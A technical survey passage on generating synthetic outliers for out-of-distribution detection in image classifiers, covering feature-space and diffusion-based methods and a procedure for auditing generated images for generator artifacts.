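$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)^{\!\top}$$

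It then draws points from each Gaussian and keeps only those whose density under that Gaussian is below a small threshold ε. The last layer computes logits for these points as it does for real images. An extra loss trains the network to give the generated points high energy and ID data low energy.

The points that remain are unusual members of a class, but they lie only slightly farther from its mean than ordinary members do. In a Gaussian with 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1, a typical sample lies about 22.6 units from the mean. One sample in 10,000 lies more than about 25.3 units away, which is only 12% farther.

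VOS can also keep a point that is rare for one class but ordinary for another, because the published formula uses only the point's density under the class that produced it. Suppose there are two features, the horse mean is at (0, 0), the deer mean is at (5, 0), and each feature again has a variance of 1. A sample at (4.4, 0) is among the least likely 1 in 10,000 horse samples, so VOS would keep it as an outlier. But it is closer to the deer mean than about 84% of deer images are. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, few samples lie in the direction of another class, so this is probably a small problem unless the classes are close together.

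The Gaussian assumption is a more general weakness. If the features of "dog" form two separate groups, say close-up faces and whole bodies, their mean lies in the gap between them. VOS then assigns the highest likelihood to this empty gap and may model its outliers on some genuine close-ups.

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, dropped this assumption. Their method, NPOS, estimates density from distances between neighbouring training points:

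1. Scale all training features to length 1, and compute the distance from each one to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. Select the points with the largest distances as boundary points.
3. Draw several candidates around each boundary point by adding Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$.
4. Keep the candidate that is farthest from its own $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

For example, suppose five training points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, $k$ is 2, and we ignore the scaling. The point at 6 becomes the boundary point because its distance to its second-nearest neighbor, 4, is the largest. If the noise produces candidates at 4.8, 6.4 and 7.1, their distances to the second-nearest training point are 1.8, 3.4 and 4.1, so NPOS keeps 7.1, which lies beyond all the training points. With $k$ = 1, it would keep 4.8, which lies in the gap between 3 and 6.

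These steps are a faster alternative to rejection sampling, which would start from randomly chosen training points and discard every candidate in a dense region. Most candidates would be discarded, so Tao and colleagues start from the sparse points. But NPOS keeps the best candidate from each group without requiring any minimum distance from the training data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a method for learning new classes over time, notes that some NPOS outliers can lie among the training samples. This is most likely when σ is small or the supposed boundary point is a sparse spot in the middle of a class.

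VOS and NPOS both add noise around ID data, so their outliers tend to lie in a narrow zone. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) argues that a detector needs more varied outliers. Its method, HamOS, moves through the space between classes and collects outliers along the way. An extra network layer maps every image to a vector of length 1, so HamOS works on a unit hypersphere.

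For a pair of neighbouring classes $u$ and $v$, HamOS measures how far a point $z$ is from both:

$$P^{\text{OOD}}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert z - z_{u(k)}\rVert_2 + \lVert z - z_{v(k)}\rVert_2\Big), \qquad U(z) = -\log P^{\text{OOD}}(z)$$

Here $z_{u(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training point of class $u$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats $U$ as the height of a landscape and $z$ as a ball rolling across it. Low ground is far from both classes, so the ball tends to roll away from them. Physicists call $U$ the potential energy, which is unrelated to the energy score.

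The ball starts at the midpoint between the two class means, rescaled to length 1. In each round, the algorithm pushes it in a random direction, and it takes a fixed number of small steps along the sphere while the slope of $U$ bends its path. The algorithm usually accepts the end point as the next outlier and starts the following round from there. Repeated rounds produce outliers at many distances from the ID data. Each outlier also depends less on the previous one than in simpler random walks, because the ball can travel far in a single round.

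Since $U$ takes only two classes into account, the ball could roll into a third. HamOS therefore estimates the density of every ID class at the end point and rejects the point if

$$\max_c P_c^{\text{ID}}(z) \;\ge\; e^{\delta}\, \max_c P_c^{\text{ID}}(b)$$

where $b$ is the starting midpoint and δ is a margin chosen in advance. This rule is only as good as the midpoint. If "cat" and "dog" overlap in feature space, the midpoint between them may itself be an ordinary pet, and the rule will then accept other points that are equally ordinary.

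### Feature vectors compared with pictures

A feature-space outlier never passes through an image decoder, the part of a generator that turns numbers into pixels, so it can't contain aliasing, compression blocks or decoder traces. This is an advantage over generated images, because a classifier trained on feature-space outliers can't use pixel artifacts as a shortcut.

A point generated in feature space may not correspond to any possible image. In a ResNet, for instance, each number in the last feature vector is an average of values that can't be negative. Adding Gaussian noise can make a near-zero feature negative, and no image could produce the resulting vector. The classifier may then learn to reject feature combinations that will never occur while remaining confident on unfamiliar photographs.

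A person can't tell by looking at a feature vector whether it represents a horse, so the manual check recommended for natural sets is impossible. The generated vectors are also specific to one network at one stage of its training, because the features change as the weights change. They can serve as training outliers, but a developer can't use them as a common test set for detectors with different networks. Generated pictures can be checked by eye and used with different networks.

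### Images from diffusion models

Most recent methods that generate images use a diffusion model. The model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a numerical representation of the prompt, called a text embedding, guides each step.

Prompts are a natural way to request ID images, such as "a high-quality photo of a hen". For outliers they are less convenient, because nobody can list everything that is not a hen. It's even harder to describe something that lies just outside the class. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, replace the words with a sampled embedding. Their method, Dream-OOD, has three stages:

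1. **Align the images with the class names.** An image encoder trains on the ID data until its embedding of each hen photograph lies close to the text embedding of "hen", and likewise for every other class. The text embeddings stay fixed and act as anchors.
2. **Sample an outlier embedding.** The method uses the NPOS procedure, so it selects image embeddings on the edge of a class, adds noise and keeps the candidate farthest from the training data.
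3. **Decode it.** The sampled embedding, rescaled to the length of the original one, takes the place of the class name in the prompt. Stable Diffusion then generates a picture from this altered prompt.

An embedding far from the ID embeddings is meant to produce a picture with different content, but nothing in the method guarantees this, as Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) point out in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The encoder determines which embeddings count as hens, but the diffusion model turns embeddings into pictures, so an embedding outside the encoder's hen region may still decode to an ordinary hen.

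NCIS obtains the image embeddings from the diffusion model itself. For each training image, it starts with the text embedding of the class name and adjusts it for a few iterations so that the model gets better at removing noise from that image. Together, the results show which embeddings produce ID images. NCIS then fits a flexible distribution to each class's embeddings and samples from its low-density regions.

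Other methods change a different stage. BOOD, as *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes it, alters the features of an ID image until they cross the classifier's decision boundary and then decodes them. *GOOD* (2025) leaves the embedding alone and uses a classifier to steer the diffusion model as it removes noise. The paper acknowledges that the outliers can only be as varied as the pre-trained diffusion model allows, and the same limit applies to Dream-OOD.

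#### SONA: replacing the object in a photograph

Dream-OOD starts each picture from random noise, so the background usually changes along with the object. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues that these outliers are too easy to detect, since a detector can often recognise them without using the object. Its method, SONA, starts from a real ID photograph instead. In one example, the photograph shows a barn and the new class is "airliner".

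SONA encodes the photograph as a latent, a compressed version on which the diffusion model operates, and adds noise up to a randomly chosen step. It then removes the noise again under special guidance. At each step, it compares the model's noise estimate with and without a class name $c$:

$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

Where this difference is large, the class name strongly affects the picture. SONA marks the 1–5% of positions with the largest absolute differences as the semantic region, using a mask $M_S$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. A second mask, $M_N$, marks the 1–5% with the smallest differences as the nuisance region, which has little to do with the class. The guidance has three terms:

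$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{ID}} &= -\,M_S(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \\
\Delta_{\text{N}} &= M_N(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \\
\Delta_{\text{OOD}} &= M_S(z_t, c_{\text{OOD}}) \odot \big(1 - M_N(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})\big) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{OOD}})
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication at each position separately. $\Delta_{\text{ID}}$ has a minus sign, so it pushes the picture away from "barn" in the places that make it look like a barn. $\Delta_{\text{N}}$ helps preserve the background by guiding the nuisance region in the original direction. $\Delta_{\text{OOD}}$ adds the airliner, except where it would extend into that background. SONA adds the three terms, multiplies the sum by a guidance scale and uses the result to correct the noise estimate.

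The amount of noise at the start still matters, because too little may leave the barn in the image and too much also erases the background. The guidance reduces both problems but can't remove them. With masks of 1–5%, the three terms together act on at most 15% of the latent at any step, so most of the background remains only because the noise didn't erase it.

The new classes also need to be chosen carefully. "Airliner" would be a mistake for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which already has an airplane class. If the new classes also appear in the test set, the comparison has the same class overlap that spoiled the first version of OpenOOD.

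SONA starts from a photograph, but it passes the whole picture through the diffusion model's encoder and decoder. Even an unchanged patch of sky may therefore carry traces of generation that the original ID photograph doesn't have.

#### SynOOD: editing towards the detector's boundary

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, a method that replaces the main object in each ID photograph with elements of its background. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, first lists what the photograph shows besides the main object. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, leaves and a railing. These words become the prompt for a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that edits existing pictures. The editing strength is below its maximum, so the result keeps much of the original appearance while the background elements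 gradually replace the panda.

SynOOD then uses an existing detector to adjust the picture. It computes the energy score of the edited picture with a ResNet-50 classifier, works out how a change in the starting noise would affect that score, updates the noise and generates the picture again. It repeats this three times. The published loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_O = m_{\text{out}} - \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{g_i(x)/\tau}$$

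where $g_i(x)$ are the classifier's logits, τ is a temperature and $m_{\text{out}}$ is a constant threshold.

This loss equals the energy plus a constant, so an update that reduces it makes the detector score the picture as closer to the ID data. That could make sense if the prompt has already removed the panda and the update brings the picture back towards the boundary. With a plus sign before the τ, the update would push the picture away from the ID data instead. Anyone reimplementing SynOOD should check the sign in the released code.

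With either sign, the formula does not stop the picture at the boundary, because the constant $m_{\text{out}}$ does not affect the direction or size of the update. The picture's final position depends on the step size and the number of repetitions. The boundary is also specific to the ResNet-50, but Li and colleagues use the pictures to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A picture that is borderline for the ResNet-50 may therefore be easy for CLIP.

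The prompt can also introduce a known class. LLaVA leaves out only the main object, so for a photograph of a ship it might suggest "bird", another CIFAR-10 class. Filtering its answers against the list of known classes would remove the obvious cases.

### Too close or too far

Every method above has to place its outliers at a suitable distance from the ID data. An outlier that is too close may still depict a known class. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this "mistaken OOD generation" in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, and detection got worse when they increased the share of ID content among the training outliers. An outlier that is too far away avoids this problem, but training on it helps the classifier little, as with the points from the large square in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

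Outliers that are too close do harm because they give the classifier contradictory instructions. Suppose that a certain kind of horse picture is equally common in the ID data and among the outliers. With ten classes and an outlier weight of 0.5, the prediction that minimises the outlier exposure loss gives "horse" a probability of

$$\frac{1 + 0.5/10}{1 + 0.5} = 70\%$$

Without the mistaken outliers, the classifier's MSP score for an ordinary horse would be 100%. The classifier still labels the image correctly, but its lower score makes the horse look like an outlier.

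No single distance setting solves this for every image, because distance in feature space corresponds only roughly to meaning. The same amount of noise may turn one image of a hen into an unknown bird and leave another recognisable as a hen. Selecting outliers after generation has the same problem, since the selection rule must also define what counts as unfamiliar without examples of natural outliers.

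#### ATOL: a separate task for the generated images

Zheng and colleagues accept that some generated images will show the wrong content and try to make them harmless. Their method, ATOL, adds a detection task in which one group of generated images stands in for the ID data and another for the outliers.

ATOL divides the latent space of a GAN, the space of random numbers from which the generator makes its images, into two regions that don't overlap. It places one Gaussian in this space for each class, at positions chosen in advance rather than fitted to data. Latent points where the Gaussians' combined density $M(z)$ exceeds a threshold τ produce auxiliary ID images, each with the label of its Gaussian. Points where $M(z) \le \tau$ produce auxiliary outliers.

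A generator could map two distant latent points to the same image, so separate latent regions don't guarantee separate images. ATOL therefore trains the generator so that distances between images correlate with distances between their latent points. Preserving distances exactly would rule out overlap, but a correlation only makes it less likely.

The classifier then trains on the real classes and the auxiliary task together. An alignment loss brings the features of the auxiliary ID images close to those of the real ID images. Once the network treats these two groups as the same, a network that separates the auxiliary outliers from the auxiliary ID images must also separate them from the real ID images.

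This reasoning applies to the network's learned features and doesn't show that an auxiliary outlier depicts something new. If an outlier looks like a real horse, the network is still trained on contradictory targets, and the alignment can only partly succeed. However, ATOL has another advantage that may matter more for generated data. Both auxiliary groups come from the same generator, so the network can't use the generator's trace to tell them apart. In the other image methods above, only the outliers have a generator's trace.

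#### Bad-OOD: keeping the middle of the range

*Bad-OOD* (2026) takes the more direct approach of sorting generated outliers by a classifier's confidence and discarding both extremes. It generates the outliers with a representation diffusion model, which applies diffusion to embeddings that summarise a whole image and needs neither labels nor prompts. It then trains a binary classifier on ID data and the generated outliers, and calibrates the classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, so that its output can serve as an anomaly score. Outliers with low confidence are probably too close to the ID data, and those with very high confidence are probably too easy. The method keeps the ones in between, which the paper reports are the most informative.

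The classifier's weakness is that it is trained on the same outliers it grades. If all of them share some trace of the generator, it may label an ordinary horse an outlier with high confidence just because the image is generated. Calibration doesn't prevent this, since the classifier would correctly detect that the image came from the generator. Also grading some generated images of known classes would help. If they too score in the middle of the range or above, the score is measuring whether an image is generated rather than whether its content is unfamiliar.

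### Outside data

Some experiments with generated outliers still use outside data, although papers often present these outliers as a way to do without it. VOS and HamOS need none, since they can sample from the features of the ID data alone. NPOS also needs no outside data for sampling, but Tao and colleagues start from CLIP's pre-trained weights in their ImageNet experiments. Lee and colleagues train their GAN on ID images but use 1,000 images from each natural outlier set to choose β and other settings.

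The diffusion methods depend on far more data. Dream-OOD takes only ID images and class names as input, but it generates outliers with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned web images from LAION-5B. That is about 60 times the size of 80 Million Tiny Images, the natural collection used for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. The web images very likely include many of the classes that appear in OOD test sets. Dream-OOD and a natural training set are therefore two ways to use natural images, and a fair comparison between them should count the images used to train the generator.

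The outside data also limits where a method makes sense. A general diffusion model's training data covers most kinds of everyday photographs that a detector is likely to receive. It may include very few images of skin lesions or factory parts, so a feature-space method or a GAN trained on the ID images could be more practical for those.

| Method | Space | Starting point | Data used beyond the ID set |
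|---|---|---|---|
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | Pixels | Random numbers | 1,000 images per natural outlier set, for tuning |
| VOS | Features | Mean and covariance of each class | None needed |
| NPOS | Features | Training points in sparse regions | None for sampling; CLIP's training images in the ImageNet experiments |
| HamOS | Features on a hypersphere | Midpoint between two classes | None needed |
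| ATOL | Pixels | Two separate regions of a GAN's latent space | No natural outliers; any outside images used to train the GAN |
| Dream-OOD | Embeddings, decoded to pixels | Image embeddings at the edge of a class | 5 billion captioned images behind Stable Diffusion |
| SONA | Pixels, through a latent | A real ID photograph | Names of new classes; the diffusion model's training images |
| SynOOD | Pixels, through a latent | A real ID photograph | Training data of Stable Diffusion 2, LLaVA and CLIP |
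| Bad-OOD | Embeddings | Random noise | Training images of the pre-trained diffusion model, where these go beyond the ID set |

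## Checking generated images for artifacts

Dream-OOD, SONA and the other methods that generate images all end with a network that computes pixels. This network can leave the same traces in every image, whether of a known class or a new one. A developer can look for these traces in the images before training or testing any OOD detector. The check takes some care because generated images also differ from photographs in ways that have little to do with the generator, such as file format.

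### Where the differences come from

Many image generators compute a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in several steps. A common layer for this, the transposed convolution, spaces the values out and fills the gaps using a small filter with learned weights. Suppose the layer doubles the length of a row of pixels with the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Every second output pixel is $w_2$ times one input value. Each pixel in between is $w_3$ times the value on its left plus $w_1$ times the value on its right. If $w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_3 = 0.98$, a flat stretch of sky with the value 1 becomes

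$$1,\; 0.98,\; 1,\; 0.98,\; 1,\; 0.98,\; \dots$$

A 2% alternation between neighboring pixels is hard to see, but it produces a sharp peak in the image's frequency spectrum at a period of two pixels. Patterns from the generator's earlier layers can have periods of four or eight pixels because later layers enlarge them.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies that found periodic, grid-like patterns in the spectra of GAN images. The spectra of images from diffusion models are closer to those of photographs. The remaining differences are unlike the GAN patterns and more specific to each model.

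In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, every picture passes through the same decoder, whatever the prompt. The edited photographs of SONA and SynOOD pass through it too. A diffusion model can also reproduce traces from its training data, so its pictures may contain something like JPEG artifacts even if nobody has compressed them.

Other differences come from how people store the files. GenImage, a large benchmark, combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, while the generated pictures are lossless PNG files in four fixed sizes. Grommelt and colleagues found much the same format mismatch in all six data sets they compared. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also describes this bias and reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed photographs.

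Grommelt and colleagues tested whether classifiers use the file format by giving uncompressed photographs of faces to a classifier trained to separate photographs from Midjourney images. It classified 80.45% of them as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, which is barely visible, it classified 94.84% as real, and at quality 60 it classified all of them as real. A photograph has no generator trace that compression could destroy, so the classifier must have learned, in part, to detect JPEG compression. Image size had a similar effect. A classifier trained on BigGAN's 128×128 images recognised most photographs, but it did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

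Prompts add differences in style and composition between generated and natural images. A collection of hen photographs includes blurred, badly lit and half-hidden birds, whereas "a high-quality photo of a hen" probably yields mostly sharp pictures with the bird in the centre. There is little direct evidence of how narrow the range of generated pictures is. The closest comes from *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026), which derived a separate prompt from each of 10,000 human artworks and generated one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

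The kernel inception distance (KID) measures how far apart two image sets are in the feature space of a pre-trained network. It was 0.018 between 5,000 of the generated images and the original human artworks, compared with almost zero between two random halves of the human artworks. The two sets therefore didn't match, even with a separate prompt for every image, although some of the distance may come from how the model renders textures.

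### A classifier for real and generated images

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers to separate real images from images made by diffusion models. In the main tests, the generators had been trained on the dataset the real images came from and used class labels instead of text prompts, which should keep differences in content small. For ImageNet, the paper used 100,000 real and 100,000 generated images for training, and 50,000 of each for validation. For CIFAR-10, it used 50,000 of each for training and 10,000 of each for validation.

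The table gives validation accuracies for three network architectures. EDM, EDM2 and U-ViT are diffusion models.

| Comparison | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and U-ViT | 99.92% | 98.04% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 and EDM | 96.25% | 89.38% | 98.43% |
| ImageNet (256×256) and U-ViT | 99.95% | 98.06% | 99.89% |
| ImageNet (512×512) and EDM2 | 99.73% | 95.15% | 86.44% |
| Two sets from U-ViT (control) | 50.83% | 50.57% | 50.18% |

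The control shows that the classifiers don't find differences where there are none. Nineteen graduate students with experience in machine learning tried to pick out the photograph from pairs of one ImageNet photograph and one U-ViT picture. They could zoom in on 4K screens, but they were far less accurate than the classifiers.

A high accuracy has a precise meaning here. With equal numbers of real and generated images, no classifier can have an error rate below half the overlap of the two distributions:

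$$1 - \text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\int \min\big(p_{\text{real}}(x),\, p_{\text{gen}}(x)\big)\, dx$$

An accuracy of 99.95% means that the distributions overlap by at most 0.1%. A low accuracy is much less informative. At 55%, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 90%, because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

This happened on CIFAR-10. The classifiers in the table started from ImageNet weights. When You and colleagues trained the same three architectures from scratch, the classifiers reached only 53% to 57% on the same comparisons. A developer who had run only the versions trained from scratch might have concluded that the generated images were almost free of artifacts.

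The differences appear throughout the image. For U-ViT and ImageNet, a ResNet-50 given only a 16×16 patch from the centre still reached 99.78% accuracy, so cropping wouldn't remove them. You et al. also filtered the images to keep only certain frequencies. Accuracy stayed high with fine detail alone or medium detail alone, and dropped only when the filter left just the broad patterns that repeat at most ten times across the image. The generator had evidently learned the general layout of light and dark better than edges and textures.

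GAN images were just as easy to separate from real ones, with accuracies of 96.85% to 99.95% for StyleGAN-XL. A GAN's own discriminator is also trained to find such differences, but You et al. explain that it has to learn from a generator that keeps changing, whereas their classifiers were trained on images from a finished one.

The paper reports image sizes but not file formats, so JPEG traces in the ImageNet photographs may have helped the classifiers. But such traces can't easily explain how a ResNet-50 also separated U-ViT's pictures from those of DiT, another diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with 99.66% accuracy.

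### Passing real images through the decoder

A successful classifier doesn't reveal which difference it has found. For latent diffusion models, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, narrowed this down by making the two sets as similar as possible. They passed each real image $x$ through the model's encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, without a prompt and without any denoising:

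$$\hat{x} = D(E(x))$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the same size as the original image and looks almost identical to it, so a classifier that separates the two has to rely on whatever the encoder and decoder changed.

A ResNet-50 trained on 179,257 photographs and their autoencoder reconstructions was tested on images from the full generation process. It detected 99.31% of images from several variants of Stable Diffusion and all 3,000 from PixArt-α, another latent diffusion model, and correctly classified 99.93% of real images. The training data contained no denoised images, so the decoder's traces must have been enough to identify the generated ones.

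These traces hardly depend on content. In a second experiment, Sundara Rajan and colleagues replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract images computed by short graphics programs. The resulting classifier still recognised 99.75% of the Stable Diffusion pictures, although it accepted only 84.98% of the real ones. This is a problem for using generated outliers, because generated images of an airliner and a hen may carry much the same trace.

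Aligning the data also removed a resizing shortcut. Corvi and colleagues had trained an earlier classifier on the same photographs, but the generated pictures in its training data all measured 256×256 pixels. The training software resized random crops to 256×256, so it only enlarged the generated pictures but shrank many of the photographs. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues gradually shrank a set of Stable Diffusion pictures, this classifier soon began to rate them as real. The ratings of the classifier trained on reconstructions changed much more slowly.

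Reconstruction isolates the effects of the encoder and decoder, so it misses artifacts from other stages, such as denoising errors and the tidy composition that a prompt may produce. It also adds an effect that ordinary generated images don't have, because the encoder discards some of the photograph's detail. Some properties of the original may also fail to carry over. For instance, the reconstructions didn't fully inherit WebP compression artifacts, and the classifier learned to associate those artifacts with real images.

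The method requires a model with an encoder and a decoder, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary GAN or to a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

### Different generators leave different traces

Thakur and colleagues trained five classifiers to separate human art from pictures by two older models, one of them Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the classifiers, with the same thresholds, on pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture. The best classifier, a linear layer on top of CLIP's image features, fell from 99.7% to 78.3% in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on human and generated art. It still recognized 99.8% of the human art but mistook 43% of the new pictures for human art.

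Its AUROC on the new pictures was still 96.6%, however, so it continued to rank most of them as more likely to be generated than the human art. The old cues had become weaker without disappearing, and many scores now fell below the fixed threshold. (Matching the prompts doesn't match size or compression, so the change of architecture may not explain the whole loss.)

Models that differ more can have almost no artifacts in common. Sundara Rajan and colleagues tried their classifier on 1,950 pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a newer model whose latent has 16 channels instead of the usual four. It recognised 9.59% of them as generated, while a version trained with each photograph and its reconstruction in the same batch recognised 25.87%. Closely related models seem to leave similar traces, as You and colleagues could separate pictures by the smallest and largest EDM2 models with an accuracy of only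 57% to 75%.

The same measurement can be higher for one generator's images than for photographs, and lower for another's. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a method that adds slight noise to images and measures how much their features change in DINOv2, a pre-trained network. The method assumes that generated images change more than photographs do. With 100 pictures per generator and 800 photographs, its AUROC was 93.1% for BigGAN but 40.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures changed less than the photographs. Zhou and Wang suspect that this is because Stable Diffusion's decoder produces locally smooth images. The AUROC for all seven generators together was 69.2%.

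Checking images from one generator doesn't show that another generator's images are free of artifacts. If a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images fails to recognise images from a newer model, those images may still contain artifacts that a newly trained classifier would easily find. A developer should also repeat the check after switching to a new version of the same generator.

### The audit

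The audit compares photographs of the ID classes with generated pictures of the same classes. The generated pictures must come from the same pipeline as the planned outliers. If the audit used the outliers themselves, a classifier could separate the two sets by recognising unfamiliar content instead of artifacts.

1. **Match size and format.** Apply the same cropping, resizing and compression to both sets, and carry out the rest of the audit on the files that the OOD detector will receive. Zhou and Wang saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95. This changed the overall AUROC of their scores by at most one point, but trained classifiers can be much more sensitive to format, as the experiment with the face photographs showed.

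Resizing also affects how well generated images can be detected. Zhou and Wang found that resizing images to 512 pixels raised the AUROC of a score based on reconstruction error from 52.8% to 91.1% for BigGAN and from 83.4% to 98.9% for Midjourney. Outliers for a CIFAR-10 detector therefore need checking at 32×32 pixels. Reducing a 512-pixel image to this size averages away most of its fine detail, and perhaps much of the generator's trace. If two sets of images are separable before their processing is matched but not afterwards, the difference probably came from processing, and the developer should use the matched files.

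2. **Compare pixel statistics and spectra.** Start with the smoothness score used earlier to find resizing faults. Then compute the Fourier transform $F(u,v)$ of each image in greyscale and average the power over all images in a set:

   $$P(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |F_i(u,v)|^2$$

Averaging the frequency spectra of many images blurs the content of individual pictures, but a pattern that occurs at the same frequency in all of them remains visible. Isolated peaks suggest upsampling or JPEG blocks. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels could come from either, because JPEG blocks are eight pixels wide and Stable Diffusion's decoder enlarges each side eightfold. Unusually low power at high frequencies means that the images are too smooth. Similar average spectra for generated and natural images are only mildly reassuring, since a classifier can use patterns that don't show up in an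 average.

Kernel inception distance (KID) is a useful addition, and safer than the more common Fréchet inception distance (FID) when the sets are small. In eight of the ten art styles that Thakur and colleagues examined, FID was lower between generated and human art than between two halves of the human art. KID showed a clear difference in all ten. The FID between the halves was probably inflated, because FID tends to be too high for small samples and each half contained only 250 images.

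3. **Train a real-versus-generated classifier.** Use equal numbers of real and generated images for every class, start from a pre-trained network, and measure accuracy on images that it has not seen. Two controls make the result easier to read. Splitting the photographs at random into two sets should give an accuracy near 50%. Compressing one of these two sets slightly more should give a much higher accuracy, and if it doesn't, the classifier is too weak for the test.

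An accuracy well above 50% means that the images differ in a way a classifier can use. An accuracy near 50% is good evidence against a strong artifact, provided both controls worked. With 2,000 test images, results between about 48% and 52% are consistent with guessing.

4. **Repeat with reconstructed images.** If the generator has an encoder and a decoder, replace the generated pictures with reconstructions of the photographs. Each photograph and its reconstruction should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. This step doesn't need a huge data set. With only 1,000 photographs and 1,000 reconstructions for training, the classifier of Sundara Rajan and colleagues caught 83.37% of generated pictures at a false positive rate of 5%. Training on the same number of ordinary generated pictures gave 46.51%. The table shows how to read steps 3 and 4 together.

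   | Generated ID images | Reconstructions | Likely explanation |
   |---|---|---|
   | Separable | Separable | The decoder leaves a trace, and other stages may add more |
   | Separable | Not separable | Denoising, prompts or a remaining difference between the files |
   | Not separable | Separable | Detail lost in the encoder, or a weak classifier in step 3 |
   | Not separable | Not separable | No strong artifact at this size |

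In the first case, one can train a third classifier to distinguish the generated images from the reconstructions. Both have passed through the decoder, so high accuracy would suggest that the differences come from denoising, the prompts or the encoder.

5. **Repeat with a second generator.** Choose one with a different architecture and, if possible, a different decoder, and train a new classifier for it. Then apply the first classifier to the second generator's pictures as well, and look at AUROC in addition to accuracy, since a fixed threshold may hide a trace that the two share. An AUROC far below 50% also means that the classifier responds to a difference. If the first classifier works on both generators, combining their pictures won't hide the trace. If each set is separable but the first classifier doesn't transfer, pictures from the second generator can help to show whether a detector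 has learned the first one's trace. If only one set is separable, the other is the better source of outliers.

A separable artifact is a risk, but it doesn't prove that a particular OOD detector uses it. The audit trains its classifier specifically to find differences between real and generated images, whereas an OOD detector may use features that respond only weakly to those differences. For example, Zhou and Wang scored each image by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs, much like the nearest-neighbour detection score. This gave an AUROC of 56.8%, while the best reconstruction-error score reached 82.5% on the same images.

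The risk is greater when the detector trains on the generated outliers. You et al. trained classifiers to distinguish real CIFAR-10 images from images generated by U-ViT. A linear classifier on the fixed features of MoCo v3, a network pre-trained without labels, reached 73.39% accuracy, while a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 99.92%. The architectures differ, but the gap suggests that a network can learn to detect a trace that is faint in its original features. Outlier exposure also fine-tunes the whole network. To find out whether a finished detector responds to the trace, a developer has to compare its scores on real and generated images of the known classes.

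## Measuring how artifacts change detection scores

An artifact can make generated outliers too easy to detect by raising their detection scores, or too hard by lowering them. To find out which, a developer can generate pictures of the known classes with the same generator and pipeline as the outliers, and score them as a generated ID control. If hens are a known class, a detector of new classes should treat a generated hen like a photographed one, so the AUROC between the control and ordinary ID photographs should be close to 50%. A higher value means that generation raises the scores, and a lower value means that it lowers them.

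### Detectors that never trained on outliers

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) measured such AUROCs for a different purpose in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Their benchmark, BROAD, treats generated images as images a detector should flag. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they generated 25 images with BigGAN and 25 with Stable Diffusion 2, and compared them with ImageNet photographs. The scores came from two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

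| | BigGAN, ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion, ResNet-50 | BigGAN, ViT | Stable Diffusion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, MSP | 41.37% | 69.81% | 54.81% | 74.74% |
| AUROC, energy | 42.35% | 73.08% | 54.80% | 77.02% |
| AUROC, ViM | 32.46% | 74.06% | 46.87% | 75.15% |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis (all layers) | 40.65% | 81.12% | 54.09% | 90.81% |
| AUROC, GradNorm | 75.65% | 55.49% | 73.79% | 70.59% |
| Classification accuracy | 88.61% | 47.38% | 86.28% | 55.77% |

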